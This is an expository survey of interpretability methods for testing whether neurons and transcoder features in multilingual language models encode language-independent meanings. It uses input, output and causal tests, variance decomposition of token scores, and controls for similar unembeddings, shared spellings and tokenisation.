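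The input test applies to the key vector. The neuron should be active when a text expresses the meaning in any language the model knows, and mostly inactive on other texts in those languages.

In the causal test, researchers strengthen or remove the neuron's contribution while the model runs. The neuron passes if this changes the meaning of the model's output in every language without changing the language it is writing in. Strengthening a dog neuron should make the model more likely to end a Spanish sentence with "perro", rather than switch to "dog". Removing its contribution should make "perro" less likely in Spanish and "dog" less likely in English.

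The output and causal tests are the main criteria for whether a feed-forward output encodes a language-independent concept. The broader claim that a neuron has the same function in every language also requires the input test.

The clearest example of a causal test uses the whole residual stream. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B pairs of translation prompts. In their main example, one prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the other for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They used activation patching, copying the residual stream vector at the last position from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. When they patched any layer up to 11, the model still wrote the Chinese word for lemon. At layers 12 to 16 it tended to write "limone", the Italian word for lemon, and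 at later layers "libro", the Italian word for book. The vector contained the output language before it contained the meaning, so patching at layers 12 to 16 could change the language without changing the meaning.

They then tried to change only the meaning. They averaged the vectors for "book" over prompts in several languages and inserted the average at the position of the French word for "lemon". The model wrote the Chinese word for "book". If each language had its own representation of "book", the average should have been an incoherent mixture. Across the test words, the model translated better from averaged vectors than it did normally. The result held for six other models.

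This is strong evidence that these models represent meanings in a form they can use for several languages, although that form might still be closest to English. It does not show that any single neuron would pass, because the copied vector contains the outputs of all earlier attention and feed-forward layers. The meaning of "book" could be spread over thousands of value vectors, each with an unreadable token list.

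Körner and colleagues applied this patching method to 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for European languages, and had native speakers check the results. Some apparent improvements in translation came from choosing a different sense of an ambiguous word. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and the unpatched model sometimes wrote "avocado" where the test expected "attorney". With the averaged vector, it wrote "attorney", presumably because most of the other languages do not use one word for both. When the patched model missed the expected word, it more often wrote something partly right, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor", than something unrelated. A causal test that accepts only exact matches would miss these partial changes in meaning.

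### Passing one test and failing another

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature (a neuron or some other direction in a model's internal vectors) that is active on text about business competition and promotes the idea of war, which makes sense in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". If a neuron like this responded to business news in every language but promoted only the English word "war", it would pass the input test for competition but fail the output test for war.

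The researchers also tested how well evidence about a neuron's inputs predicts its effect on outputs, and vice versa. One language model described 2,560 feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and another wrote sentences that should activate each neuron according to its description. These sentences activated the neuron more than neutral ones did in 85.6% of cases when the description came from activating texts, and in 71.2% when it came from the neuron's promoted tokens. Guessing would give about 50%. Descriptions from promoted tokens did better when the task was to recognise text that Llama had written with the neuron amplified. A token list is therefore informative about when a neuron is active, but it cannot replace the input test.

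Even a readable list can fail to predict what the model writes. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) studied features from sparse autoencoders, which are trained networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions. One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model had a list of variants of "primary" and was active on that word. Amplifying it did not make the model write "primary"; at high strength, the model repeated "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. The list described what the feature detected in the input. By contrast, a feature in layer 22 had a list containing forms of "hair", and amplifying it produced text about hair, but none of the tokens that most activated it were on the list.

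Among the features that Arad and colleagues sampled, those whose list closely matched their activating tokens were typically in the first half of the layers, and those with a strong effect on the output were typically in the last third. Few features had both properties. These features were not neurons, so the proportions may not carry over, but the same problem arises for neurons. If the list for a value vector in an early layer contains "dog" in five languages, it may reflect how the model processes those words as input, and the vector may have little effect on which of them the model outputs.

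Neurons can also suppress what they detect. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 models. They found that many neurons in the early-middle layers add roughly the same direction that they detect, while neurons that reduce it are more common in later layers. A late neuron might therefore respond to dogs in every language and lower the scores of "dog", "perro" and "Hund". This neuron would pass the input test, but the translations would be at the bottom of its value vector's ranking.

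Success on the input test does not establish success on the output test. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that activations are more alike for pairs of translated sentences than for unrelated pairs, especially in middle layers. From this it infers that the model encodes similar concepts across languages, assuming that value vectors encode such concepts. The similarity in activations is good evidence of success on the input test, but an output test would still have to check the assumption about value vectors.

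A negative causal result is also ambiguous. If three neurons promote the words for "dog", ablating one may change almost nothing, although all three would pass the output test. Amplifying neurons, and ablating them in groups as well as singly, helps resolve the ambiguity.

### Separating meaning from language in the scores

A top-30 list is a crude version of the output test, because it ignores every token below the cut-off. A more sensitive version begins with a fixed set of meanings, takes the word for each meaning in each language, and uses the scores of all these words. If $e_{c,\ell}$ is the unembedding row of the word for meaning $c$ in language $\ell$, it can be written as a sum:

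$$e_{c,\ell} = \bar{e} + \mu_c + \lambda_\ell + r_{c,\ell}$$

Here $\bar{e}$ is the average of all the rows in the set. The meaning part $\mu_c$ is what the translations of one word have in common, and the language part $\lambda_\ell$ is what the words of one language have in common. The remainder $r_{c,\ell}$ belongs to one word in one language. A token's score is a dot product with the value vector $v$, so it splits in the same way:

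$$v \cdot e_{c,\ell} = v \cdot \bar{e} + v \cdot \mu_c + v \cdot \lambda_\ell + v \cdot r_{c,\ell}$$

The term $v \cdot \bar{e}$ is the same for every word and does not affect their relative probabilities. The other three terms show how much of the vector's effect depends on meaning, on language, and on particular combinations of the two. With $M$ meanings and $N$ languages, and $s_{c,\ell}$ as the score, the total variation divides exactly into three sums:

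$$\sum_{c,\ell}(s_{c,\ell}-\bar{s})^2 = N\sum_c(\bar{s}_c-\bar{s})^2 + M\sum_\ell(\bar{s}_\ell-\bar{s})^2 + \sum_{c,\ell}(s_{c,\ell}-\bar{s}_c-\bar{s}_\ell+\bar{s})^2$$

In this formula, $\bar{s}$ is the average score, $\bar{s}_c$ is the average for one meaning, and $\bar{s}_\ell$ is the average for one language. Statisticians call the last sum the interaction.

The next table is a constructed illustration with three meanings, three languages and four invented value vectors.

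| Token | Shared "dog" | Spanish direction | "perro" only | Dog plus Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| perro | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Hund | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| árbol | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Baum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| window | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ventana | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Fenster | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Meaning share** | 96% | 1% | 25% | 50% |
| **Language share** | 1% | 96% | 25% | 50% |
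| **Interaction share** | 3% | 3% | 50% | 0% |

For the shared "dog" vector, the average score is 15/9, or about 1.67, and the squared deviations from it add up to 52. The averages for the three meanings are 5, 0 and 0, which gives a meaning sum of 50. The language averages are 2, 1.67 and 1.33, which gives a language sum of 0.67. The remaining 1.33 is interaction.

The last two vectors both rank "perro" first, so the top token alone doesn't distinguish them. The "perro" vector affects one word and has a large interaction share. The other vector adds a dog meaning to a general boost for Spanish words, so it also promotes "dog" and "ventana", and its interaction share is zero.

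The percentages depend on the size of the table. In this small one, a vector that promotes a single word has a meaning share of 25%. With 101 meanings and 135 languages, it would have shares of 0.7% for meaning, 1.0% for language and 98.3% for interaction. Researchers therefore can't set one cut-off for all studies. A high meaning share also doesn't show that a vector carries a single concept, since a vector that promoted dogs and windows equally in every language would score 100%.

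A high meaning share doesn't guarantee success on the causal test either. At an activation of 2, the shared "dog" vector multiplies the odds of "perro" against "dog" by $e^{2(5-6)}$, or about 0.14. If "perro" was five times as likely as "dog" in a Spanish text beforehand, "dog" becomes the more likely word, even though language accounts for only 1% of the variation in the vector's scores.

*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) applied the same split to real representations of 101 basic concepts in 135 languages, taken from the encoder of Meta's translation model NLLB-200. For words on their own, meaning accounted for 44.7% of the variation, language for 25.7% and the interaction for 29.6%. When each word was placed in the English sentence "I saw a … near the river", the meaning share rose to 64.4% and the language share dropped to 3.8%. The interaction stayed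 at about 30%, which suggests that a simple sum of meaning and language is only an approximation. These results are for internal vectors of a translation model, not value vectors or unembedding rows, and an ordinary language model may have less shared meaning.

The language part of a representation also reflects differences other than language. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that translating a text also changes its wording and tokenisation, and calls the result "language-associated variation". When it tests the effect of removing supposed language directions, it therefore also removes, as controls, random directions and directions along which representations vary strongly for any reason.

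Activations vary from one text to the next, which adds noise to the interaction when researchers apply the same split to them. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) handles this in a similar analysis of feed-forward activations. It divides the observations into two halves, estimates every component in each half and takes the dot product of each component's two estimates. Patterns that appear in both halves give a large product, while random variation mostly cancels out. Scores from value vectors don't have this sampling noise because the weights are fixed, though they still depend on the choice of test words.

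### Translations with similar unembedding vectors

If a value vector points along the unembedding row for "dog", its score for "perro" is proportional to $e_{\text{perro}} \cdot e_{\text{dog}}$. When the two rows are similar, "perro" will appear high in the list of tokens ranked by score, even if the neuron has never been active on Spanish text. The list would then look multilingual only because the unembedding rows are similar.

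Multilingual models can differ greatly in whether their token vectors place translations near each other. Wen-Yi and Mimno (2023), in *Hyperpolyglot LLMs*, compared the input embeddings of two model families, mT5 and XLM-RoBERTa. In mT5, a token's 50 nearest neighbours came from an average of 7.61 writing systems or character types, and many were translations. In XLM-RoBERTa, the average was 1.64. The neighbours of "Nike" in mT5 included the company's name in Japanese, Arabic and Korean script, whereas in XLM-RoBERTa they were other brands and names in Latin script, such as "Adidas" and "Sony". Neither training objective explicitly rewards placing translations together, and Wen-Yi and Mimno could not determine why the families differ.

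A neuron that had learned only the English word would tend to produce a multilingual list in a model with embeddings like mT5's, and an English list in a model with embeddings like XLM-RoBERTa's. These are input embeddings, so researchers would also have to measure the unembedding matrix in models where it is separate.

The natural control is the list that the English word's own row produces. Researchers can multiply $e_{\text{dog}}$ by the unembedding matrix and compare the result with the neuron's list. They can also remove the English word's direction from the value vector and look at what remains:

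$$v' = v - \frac{v \cdot e_{\text{dog}}}{e_{\text{dog}} \cdot e_{\text{dog}}}\, e_{\text{dog}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rows for "dog" and "perro" both have length 1, their dot product is 0.5, and the neuron gives "dog" a score of 4. The English word alone then predicts a score of 2 for "perro". Subtracting this prediction leaves nothing if the actual score is 2, but leaves 1.5 unexplained by the English word if the actual score is 3.5. The same check has to be repeated with the other languages' words in place of "dog", because the neuron could have learned the Spanish word first.

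If nothing remains after the control, the neuron still makes "perro" more likely and may still pass the causal test, but the link between "dog" and "perro" would be a property of the unembedding matrix. Any vector in the direction of "dog" would have the same effect, so thousands of such neurons would not be separate evidence of shared concepts.

The arrangement of word vectors can also hide a shared meaning. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) found that the two strongest directions of variation in a set of English and Japanese word vectors largely separated the languages. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) compared whole sentences in 18 languages and found that, in 36.2% of comparisons, a sentence was closer to an unrelated sentence in its own language than to its translation. If unembedding rows have a similar arrangement, a value vector with a small preference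 for English could have only English words in its top 30 and still favour "perro" over all other Spanish words.

The remedy is to compare each word with others in its own language, for example by subtracting each language's average score before ranking. Mathewson tested the equivalent step on the translation model, using the ratio of the average distance between different concepts to the average distance between translations. A ratio of about 1 means translations are no closer to one another than different concepts. Subtracting the language averages raised the ratio for isolated words from 1.15 to 2.46.

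### Lists without foreign words

An English-only list of tokens may just reflect the model's vocabulary. Wen-Yi and Mimno found only 40% of mT5's tokens and 48% of XLM-RoBERTa's in a set of multilingual dictionaries, although both models have vocabularies of around 250,000 tokens. In *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, Trott and Rivière (2026) compared 20 English or Spanish models with 4 multilingual ones. They found that the multilingual models split the same words into more tokens, even though English and Spanish are usually among the best-covered languages.

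Researchers should therefore report how many translations have a whole-word token, and preferably test only meanings that have one in every language. A translation's rank is also more informative than whether it is in the top 30. In a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, a translation ranked 400th misses the top 30 but is still in the top 0.2%.

When a word has several tokens, many studies use only the first. For "nuage", French for "cloud", Dumas and colleagues used the fragment "nu" as the expected continuation. They added up the probabilities of the first tokens of all suitable synonyms and excluded combinations in which two of the compared sets shared a first token. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) also scores only the first token of a split translation. Using only the first token is reasonable when the prompt leaves few plausible answers, but a value vector has no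 prompt, so "nu" could equally be the start of "numéro".

Körner and colleagues avoid first-token scoring because "organ" and "organizer" may start with the same token, so a model could appear to be right and then write the wrong word. They instead check the whole word after the model finishes writing it. A neuron can be checked this way only in a causal test, since a single value vector can't show which fragments would come next. In languages with few whole-word tokens, the output test may not give a usable result.

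### Shared spellings and inexact translations

Like "chat", the token "war" belongs to more than one language, since it is also German for "was". French "coin" means "corner" and "tour" can mean "tower". EuroLLM sometimes copied both words instead of translating them into English. A neuron that promotes "coin" in French and English text might be promoting two meanings or only a spelling.

Sharing a token may even give unrelated words similar representations in the model. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) compared how models represent the same token in two languages. For English paired with Turkish, Chinese, Arabic or Swahili, tokens with different meanings in the two languages had more similar representations than tokens with matching meanings. Similarity between two uses of one token is therefore poor evidence of a shared concept.

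Cognates and loanwords cause a milder version of the problem. If a vector promotes "radio", "Radio" and "rádio", the cause may be the meaning or the letters, so a list with "dog", "собака" and "犬" is much stronger evidence of a language-independent concept. In Mathewson's experiment, modern loanwords such as "coffee", "radio" and "internet" had unusually similar representations across languages, but they also had about twice as much spelling overlap as the comparison words. For the basic vocabulary, spelling similarity explained only 1.2% of the differences in how closely translations matched, and the ratio of distances rose to 2.60 when the comparison included only languages with different scripts.

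Words in different scripts are not enough to establish a language-independent concept, though. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) projected the average outputs of attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) that Gemma 3 4B uses for translation. The list for a head that helps preserve the meaning of a sentence included "Sociedad", "Employees", "Bronx", the Vietnamese name "Nguyễn" and fragments of Cyrillic words. These entries come from different languages and scripts but share no common meaning. A head like this may carry an instruction to translate, which no particular word expresses.

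Token lists for heads that set the output language were misleading in another way. For translation into Swahili, the top tokens included "Tanzania", "African", "Kenya" and "Zambia". An annotator would probably call this a single-language concept, African geography in English. But in the larger Gemma 3 12B, ablating only 1% of the heads of this type left the model unable to keep to the target language when it translated from English. This causal test shows a language direction, although the token list looks like a topic. These are attention heads, but vocabulary projection could lead to the same error with feed-forward neurons.

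Many words have no exact equivalent in other languages. French "femme" means both "woman" and "wife", and Spanish "mañana" means both "morning" and "tomorrow". In Mathewson's results, words for people matched closely across languages, while pronouns and words such as "this" matched least. Some languages have separate words for a "we" that includes the listener and a "we" that doesn't, so "we" has no single meaning across languages that a neuron could encode.

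Researchers can reduce this problem by checking the translations before they test a neuron. *Locally Measuring Cross-lingual Lexical Alignment* (2024) describes a simple method that finds the 100 nearest neighbours of a word and of its translation, each in its own language, and counts how many of them correspond. If few do, a neuron that does not link the two words may be representing their meanings correctly.

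Inexact translations can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. Russian "рука" covers both "hand" and "arm". Mathewson found that when several language families use one word for two concepts, the translation model tends to represent those concepts more similarly. If a value vector promotes "hand", "arm", "mano", "brazo" and "рука", an English speaker might count two concepts where a Russian speaker would count one. Researchers need to decide in advance which words count as translations, since otherwise almost any multilingual list could qualify.

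## What the promoted tokens of multilingual models show

The output test would be easy to run on a multilingual model, since it needs only the model's weights and a list of translations. However, no published study appears to apply it across a model's neurons, or even to count the languages among the promoted tokens of value vectors. Geva and colleagues annotated tokens for meaning and grammar, but in models trained on English. For multilingual models, the evidence consists of a few printed lists, a study of the neurons that help produce a translation, and work on transcoders, which are trained to imitate feed-forward layers. These examples show which kinds of list exist, but not how common each kind is.

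### Lists from individual value vectors

As an example of plain vocabulary projection, the table shows the results for seven of the first 20 value vectors in layer 13 of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small multilingual model with 16 layers. Entries that look identical are separate tokens that differ in a leading space.

| Neuron | Five highest-ranked tokens | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | coming, Coming, Coming, coming, Up | 0.312 |
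| 14 | det, det, Det, Det, DET | 0.225 |
| 9 | St, St, st, -st, -St | 0.206 |
| 19 | leh, تص, recher, Labels, abs | 0.090 |
| 13 | disconnected, connection, connect, 负, disconnect | 0.087 |
| 17 | inf, subscript, ोह, sâu, Lad | 0.075 |
| 2 | aph, appen, Essen, usi, чення | 0.057 |

The clearest lists also have the highest scores, and they consist mostly of spelling variants of one string, such as "coming" or "det". None of the 20 lists groups translations of one word, as "dog, perro, Hund" would. The lists that mix scripts have low scores and no common meaning. Neuron 17's list, for example, combines a Hindi fragment with Vietnamese "sâu" (deep) and English "subscript". A vector that doesn't align with any particular token would tend to produce such a list, because its highest-ranked tokens could come from anywhere in a multilingual vocabulary. Counting the languages in each list would therefore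 make some of the least readable vectors appear the most multilingual.

This ranking uses absolute scores, so a positive activation may suppress a token near the top. For neuron 13, "connect" and "disconnect" could have scores with opposite signs. The sample is also too small to rule out shared neurons. If 1% of the neurons in this layer promoted translations of one word, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them 82% of the time.

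In the examples that Avrahamy and colleagues print for ROTATE, only one output channel mixes languages. It belongs to the Gemma neuron and contains English "until", Spanish "hasta" and French "jusqu". The other 11 output channels contain only English words, punctuation or code. The neuron also has a gate channel for "until", and one of its strongest negative activations is on an English sentence containing "it wasn't until 1817". In that sentence, the neuron responds to an English construction and promotes equivalents in three languages.

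The pairing of "until" and "hasta" is the best example of a shared output from a single neuron, but it has not passed the output test. ROTATE does not preserve the neuron's original ranking, so "hasta" may be much lower in that ranking. The two tokens could also appear together because their unembedding rows are similar. Avrahamy and colleagues were not studying multilingual neurons and did not run the control for this.

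### Lists from whole-layer outputs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) projected a larger set of directions. They used sparse autoencoders to split the summed output of each feed-forward layer in Llama 3.2 1B into features, about two million in total. They kept only features that were active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples for at least one of 15 languages. Of these, 540 were specific to one language, meaning every other language activated them less than half as often, and 503 were shared by several languages.

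When the researchers multiplied the language-specific features by the unembedding matrix, features from early layers promoted generic tokens, often in English or a mixture of languages, while features from deeper layers increasingly promoted words of one language. The mixed lists in early layers are weak evidence of shared meanings because vocabulary projection is least reliable there, and unreadable vectors also produce mixed lists. Projections of the 503 shared features would have been more informative, but the researchers did not report them.

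The frequency threshold also excludes features for most word meanings. A feature for dogs would not be active on a tenth of all tokens in any language, so the similar totals of 540 and 503 don't measure how often the model shares such concepts across languages. Suppressing the features common to all 15 languages raised the model's perplexity in every language, by 10% to 26% at the strongest setting. The model evidently relies on these features in every language, but a general rise in perplexity doesn't show what they represent.

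In *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 100 translations from English to Chinese. They measured how similar in direction the inputs and outputs of each whole feed-forward layer were to the unembedding rows of the source and target words. In the first 14 layers, the inputs had almost no similarity to the English source word. Similarity to random English words stayed near zero in every layer, so the later similarity to the source word could not come from a general preference for English. But the study did not test equivalents in other languages, such as French or Spanish, so it cannot show whether a layer also promotes those.

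### Neurons that help produce a translation

Li, Cao and Liu (2026), in *FFN Lens*, studied the neurons that contribute most to a translated word. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 3 12B on two tasks. In the translation task, the prompt contains a few word pairs and then a new word to translate. In the cloze task, it describes something in one language, such as a fruit often used in pies, and the model has to name it in another. They analysed the last position of the prompt, where the model chooses the first token of its answer. By their measure, feed-forward layers contributed an average of 90.77% of the movement towards the answer in a multilingual example, and attention layers contributed the rest.

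For each layer, the method first calculates every neuron's contribution to the score of the answer token $t$, which is $m_i\,(e_t \cdot v_i)$, and keeps the neurons with the largest contributions. In Llama 3.1 8B there are 40 of these per layer, out of 14,336. The key vectors of the chosen neurons become the columns of a matrix $K$, and the method projects the residual stream vector $x$ onto the space that they span:

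$$x' = K(K^\top K)^{-1}K^\top x$$

Finally, it multiplies $x'$ by the unembedding matrix and lists the five highest-scoring tokens.

The projection keeps the part of the state that affects the chosen neurons. The rest, $x - x'$, is perpendicular to all their key vectors, so $k_i \cdot x' = k_i \cdot x$ for each of these neurons. If "see" and German "sehen" come out on top, the neurons are responding to a part of the state that points towards both words. (The formulas give each neuron a single key vector. All three models have gated neurons with two input vectors, and the paper does not specify which of them $K$ contains.)

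The next table shows a selection of layers from one example, the translation of "see" into Spanish "ver".

| Layer | Top tokens in the neurons' input | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 网络, Harga, Price, Цена, Precio | Mostly words for "price" |
| 36 | seeing, Seeing, sehen, Seeing, see | "See" in English and German |
| 37 | seeing, vedere, 見る, melihat, see | "See" in English, Italian, Japanese and Indonesian |
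| 38 | see, seeing, 看到, see, thấy | "See" in English, Chinese and Vietnamese |
| 40 | Orden, sospe, regres, Orden, receta | Spanish words and fragments |
| 41 | Ver, Ver, ver, ver, VER | The Spanish answer |
| 43 | เว, vé, vä, vä, Vé | A syllable similar to "ve" |

Li and colleagues divide this progression into three stages. In "latent translation", the tokens are not real words or are unrelated to one another and to the answer. In "semantic mapping", they are synonyms of the source word, and in "self emphasis", they are parts of the answer. The researchers assigned the labels mainly with WordNet, a database of word meanings, and used Google Translate for other languages. Labelling by GPT-4o gave similar results.

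The stages generally appeared in this order in all three models and both tasks. For translation into Spanish, an average of 2.3 layers in Llama, 2.6 in Qwen and 3.2 in Gemma met the definition of semantic mapping. Latent translation covered an average of 5.6 layers in Llama, 9.9 in Qwen and 4.5 in Gemma. These counts come from the upper half of each model, where many layers fit none of the three labels.

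In the other long example, the model translates "goals" into German "tore". At layer 34 the list contains "target" and its Chinese equivalents 目标 and 目標, and at layer 36 it contains only forms of English "goal". At layer 40 it includes unrelated German words such as "Mitarbeiter" (employees) and "Einfluss" (influence), and by layer 46 it contains only forms of "Tor", the singular of "Tore". "Tore" are the goals in a football match, while 目标 is an aim or a target, so the multilingual list at layer 34 expresses a different sense of "goals" than the translation does.

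Both examples also contain lists of tokens in several scripts that share a sound rather than a meaning. At layer 43, the input for "tore" includes Korean 토, Persian تو, Latin "TO" and Cyrillic "То", which all spell roughly the same syllable. At layer 24, the "see" example includes "price" in four languages. These tokens do share a meaning, but it has no apparent connection to the task.

### What the neurons receive and what they add

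The lists describe the neurons' input, although they may look like promoted tokens. The method uses the value vectors only to select neurons. Replacing each selected neuron's value vector with another that promotes "ver" equally strongly would therefore leave the lists unchanged.

The selection shows that these neurons contribute to the answer, so their outputs favour "ver", but it does not show whether they also favour French "voir" or English "see". A neuron that responds to the idea of seeing in any language and promotes only the Spanish word would be consistent with the published lists. None of the 15 tokens at layers 36 to 38 is Spanish, although the neurons there help produce a Spanish word. This suggests that at least some of the change from a shared meaning to a specific language happens between the neurons' input and their output, which would make their value vectors less language-independent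 than their key vectors. The researchers could check this by multiplying the value vectors of the same 40 neurons by the unembedding matrix.

Even as a description of the input, the semantic mapping label is not a test for a multilingual concept, because a layer qualifies if its tokens are synonyms of the source word, which is always English in the examples. When Llama translates "near" into Spanish "próximo", the tokens listed at layer 27 are "closest", "close", "closer", "nearer" and "nearest". An entirely English list therefore counts the same as one in four languages, and the paper does not report how many lists of each type it found.

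The lists also lack a control. Li and colleagues could have projected the same state onto the key vectors of 40 other active neurons. If "see" and "sehen" had appeared again, they would reflect the general contents of the residual stream at that layer rather than something specific to the neurons that promote "ver".

To test whether the stages are real, the researchers compared the spaces spanned by the selected key vectors in different layers, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. When Llama translated "yes" into Spanish "sí", the similarity between layers 29 and 30 reached 0.82. Two random spaces of this size would score about 0.08, so the selected neurons in these layers respond to much the same directions. This is good evidence for the stages, but it again comes from key vectors.

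Ablation provides evidence about the neurons' effects. Li and colleagues set the contributions of the selected neurons to zero, one stage at a time.

| Stage removed | Predictions that changed | Fall in the correct token's probability | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent translation | 32.14% | 0.24 | 5,100 |
| Semantic mapping | 62.00% | 0.46 | 10,700 |
| Self emphasis | 37.36% | 0.31 | 147 |

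Removing the semantic mapping neurons did the most damage. The number of neurons doesn't explain this, because latent translation covered more layers than semantic mapping in all three models. However, Li and colleagues selected all these neurons for their large contributions to the answer, so removing them should lower its probability whatever they represent. They report no comparison with random neurons or with neurons that have equally large outputs but a different role. They also don't say which model the results come from or how many examples they used.

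More importantly for language independence, they do not report what the model wrote when its prediction changed. A change from "ver" to "see" or "voir" would mean that the neurons encoded the choice of Spanish, while a change to another Spanish verb would mean that they encoded the meaning. Both kinds of change would count towards the 62%.

The semantic mapping stage has some connection with correct translation. In a test on Gemma with 1,000 words for each of three language pairs, Li and colleagues used the absence of the stage to predict wrong answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this predictor alone scored between 0.60 and 0.71. Adding it to a standard measure of the model's uncertainty raised that measure's score by 0.005 to 0.016. The gain is small, but it suggests that models translate better when the neurons that produce the answer respond to the source word's meaning.

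### Transcoder features shared across languages

A transcoder allows researchers to follow a meaning from the input to the output word. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied a version called a cross-layer transcoder to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Each feature in it responds to the residual stream at one layer and has a separate output vector for that layer and every later one. The imitated output of layer $\ell'$ is

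$$\hat{o}_{\ell'} = b_{\ell'} + \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} D_{\ell \to \ell'}\, z_\ell$$

where $z_\ell$ contains the activations of the features at layer $\ell$, the columns of $D_{\ell \to \ell'}$ are their output vectors, and $b_{\ell'}$ is a constant. This resembles the weighted sum of value vectors, and researchers can project the output vectors in the same way. But a feature is a learned unit that may combine the effects of many neurons. If a feature has the same effect in several languages, that is evidence about what the feed-forward layers do together, even if no single neuron does the same.

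Lindsey and colleagues prompted the model for the opposite of "small" with equivalent prompts in English, French and Chinese, and traced which features influenced the answer. One group of features represented smallness, another represented the request for an opposite, and a third promoted the idea "large". Of the 27 features in these multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 of them had enough influence to remain in the simplified diagrams for all three. The model therefore used much of the same process in each language, but some features had more influence in some languages than in others.

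Separate features tracked the language of the prompt. Some responded to an opening quotation mark in French text, for example, or to the beginning of a Chinese document. These activated later features that promote a word in a particular language, such as the Chinese word for "big". The answer depended on both the shared features for "large" and the features that selected the word in the right language.

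The shared "large" features are closer to a language-independent output than anything in the lists of tokens that single neurons promote, because they act directly on the output words of several languages. But their effect is often stronger on English "large" or "big" than on the equivalents in other languages. Answers in those languages depend more on the language-specific features.

One of the later features raises the scores of words for "large" in Romance languages such as French and lowers them in other languages, especially English. An adequate description of its output vector has to include both its meaning and its strong language preference. This feature would have a large interaction share in the split of token scores into meaning, language and interaction.

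Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by exchanging groups of features:

- They suppressed the features for opposites and inserted features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the appropriate language.
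- They replaced the early features that detect the prompt's language, which changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

Together, these experiments nearly satisfy the causal test, since they change meaning and language separately. They are also more specific than the experiments by Dumas and colleagues, which copied a whole residual stream vector, because each exchange involves a small group of features. The main limitation is that the evidence comes from a few simple prompts in three languages. The synonym features also needed about six times their normal activation, and the answer changed only at about four times. Such high settings suggest the selected features are only part of the mechanism.

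A feature can also carry a shared meaning without promoting any related words. The features for opposites help the model get from "small" to "large" mainly by changing which positions the attention layers draw on, so a projection of their output vectors might not contain "opposite" or "large" in any language. If some neurons work the same way, even a complete survey of token lists would underestimate how much the model shares between languages.

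### How widespread the shared features are

To test more than a few prompts, Lindsey and colleagues used paragraphs on many topics with French and Chinese translations. For each pair of translations, they divided the number of features active in both texts by the number active in either, then did the same for unrelated paragraphs as a comparison. This overlap was greatest in the middle layers and low at the beginning and end. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, particularly between languages with different writing systems.

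In a preliminary follow-up, *Features & In-context learning*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) noticed that the overlap in active features between languages rises with the length of the text. Longer texts might just give irrelevant features more chances to become active in both languages. To check, they compared the first and last sentences, which are similar in length, of matching English and French paragraphs. The last sentences tended to share more features than the first. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences tended to share fewer, so they concluded that the model builds a richer representation of the meaning as it processes more text. Short prompts may therefore underestimate how much a model shares between languages.

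Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, investigated how the training data affects sharing. They trained small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with an English share between 20% and 90%, and another model on the four other languages without any English. They then trained a transcoder for each model and gave every feature a multilingual score:

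$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

Here $p_l$ is the share of the feature's activating passages in language $l$, given equal amounts of text in each language. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

The average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the output, regardless of the share of English. The model without English showed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. Shared features can therefore develop without a dominant language, at least in small models. But the score measures when a feature is active, not what its output vector promotes, and even a feature that responds to commas in five languages would score 1.

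Harrasse and colleagues multiplied output vectors by the unembedding matrix only when studying how further training on one language changed the features. They do not report how many languages a typical feature promotes. The transcoders also only approximated the feed-forward layers, since training stopped once they explained more than 70% of the variation in the layers' outputs.

### Features that choose the output language

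Harrasse and colleagues found a small number of features in the last layers of these models that were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. They switched off the features for one language and inserted those for another, using activations from a translated prompt. The answer in the new language moved substantially up the model's ranking, but it usually became the first choice only after further changes or a search for the right intervention strength. As in Claude, the features that select a language are at least partly separate from those that represent meaning.

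The paper also reports that the features specific to one language overlap with those specific to another by 77% to 89% on average. These figures contradict its own definition, which requires at least half of the passages that activate a French-specific feature to be French. A feature could be specific to both French and German only if exactly half of those passages were French and the other half German. The overlap should therefore be close to zero, and the published percentages cannot be used as evidence that languages share features.

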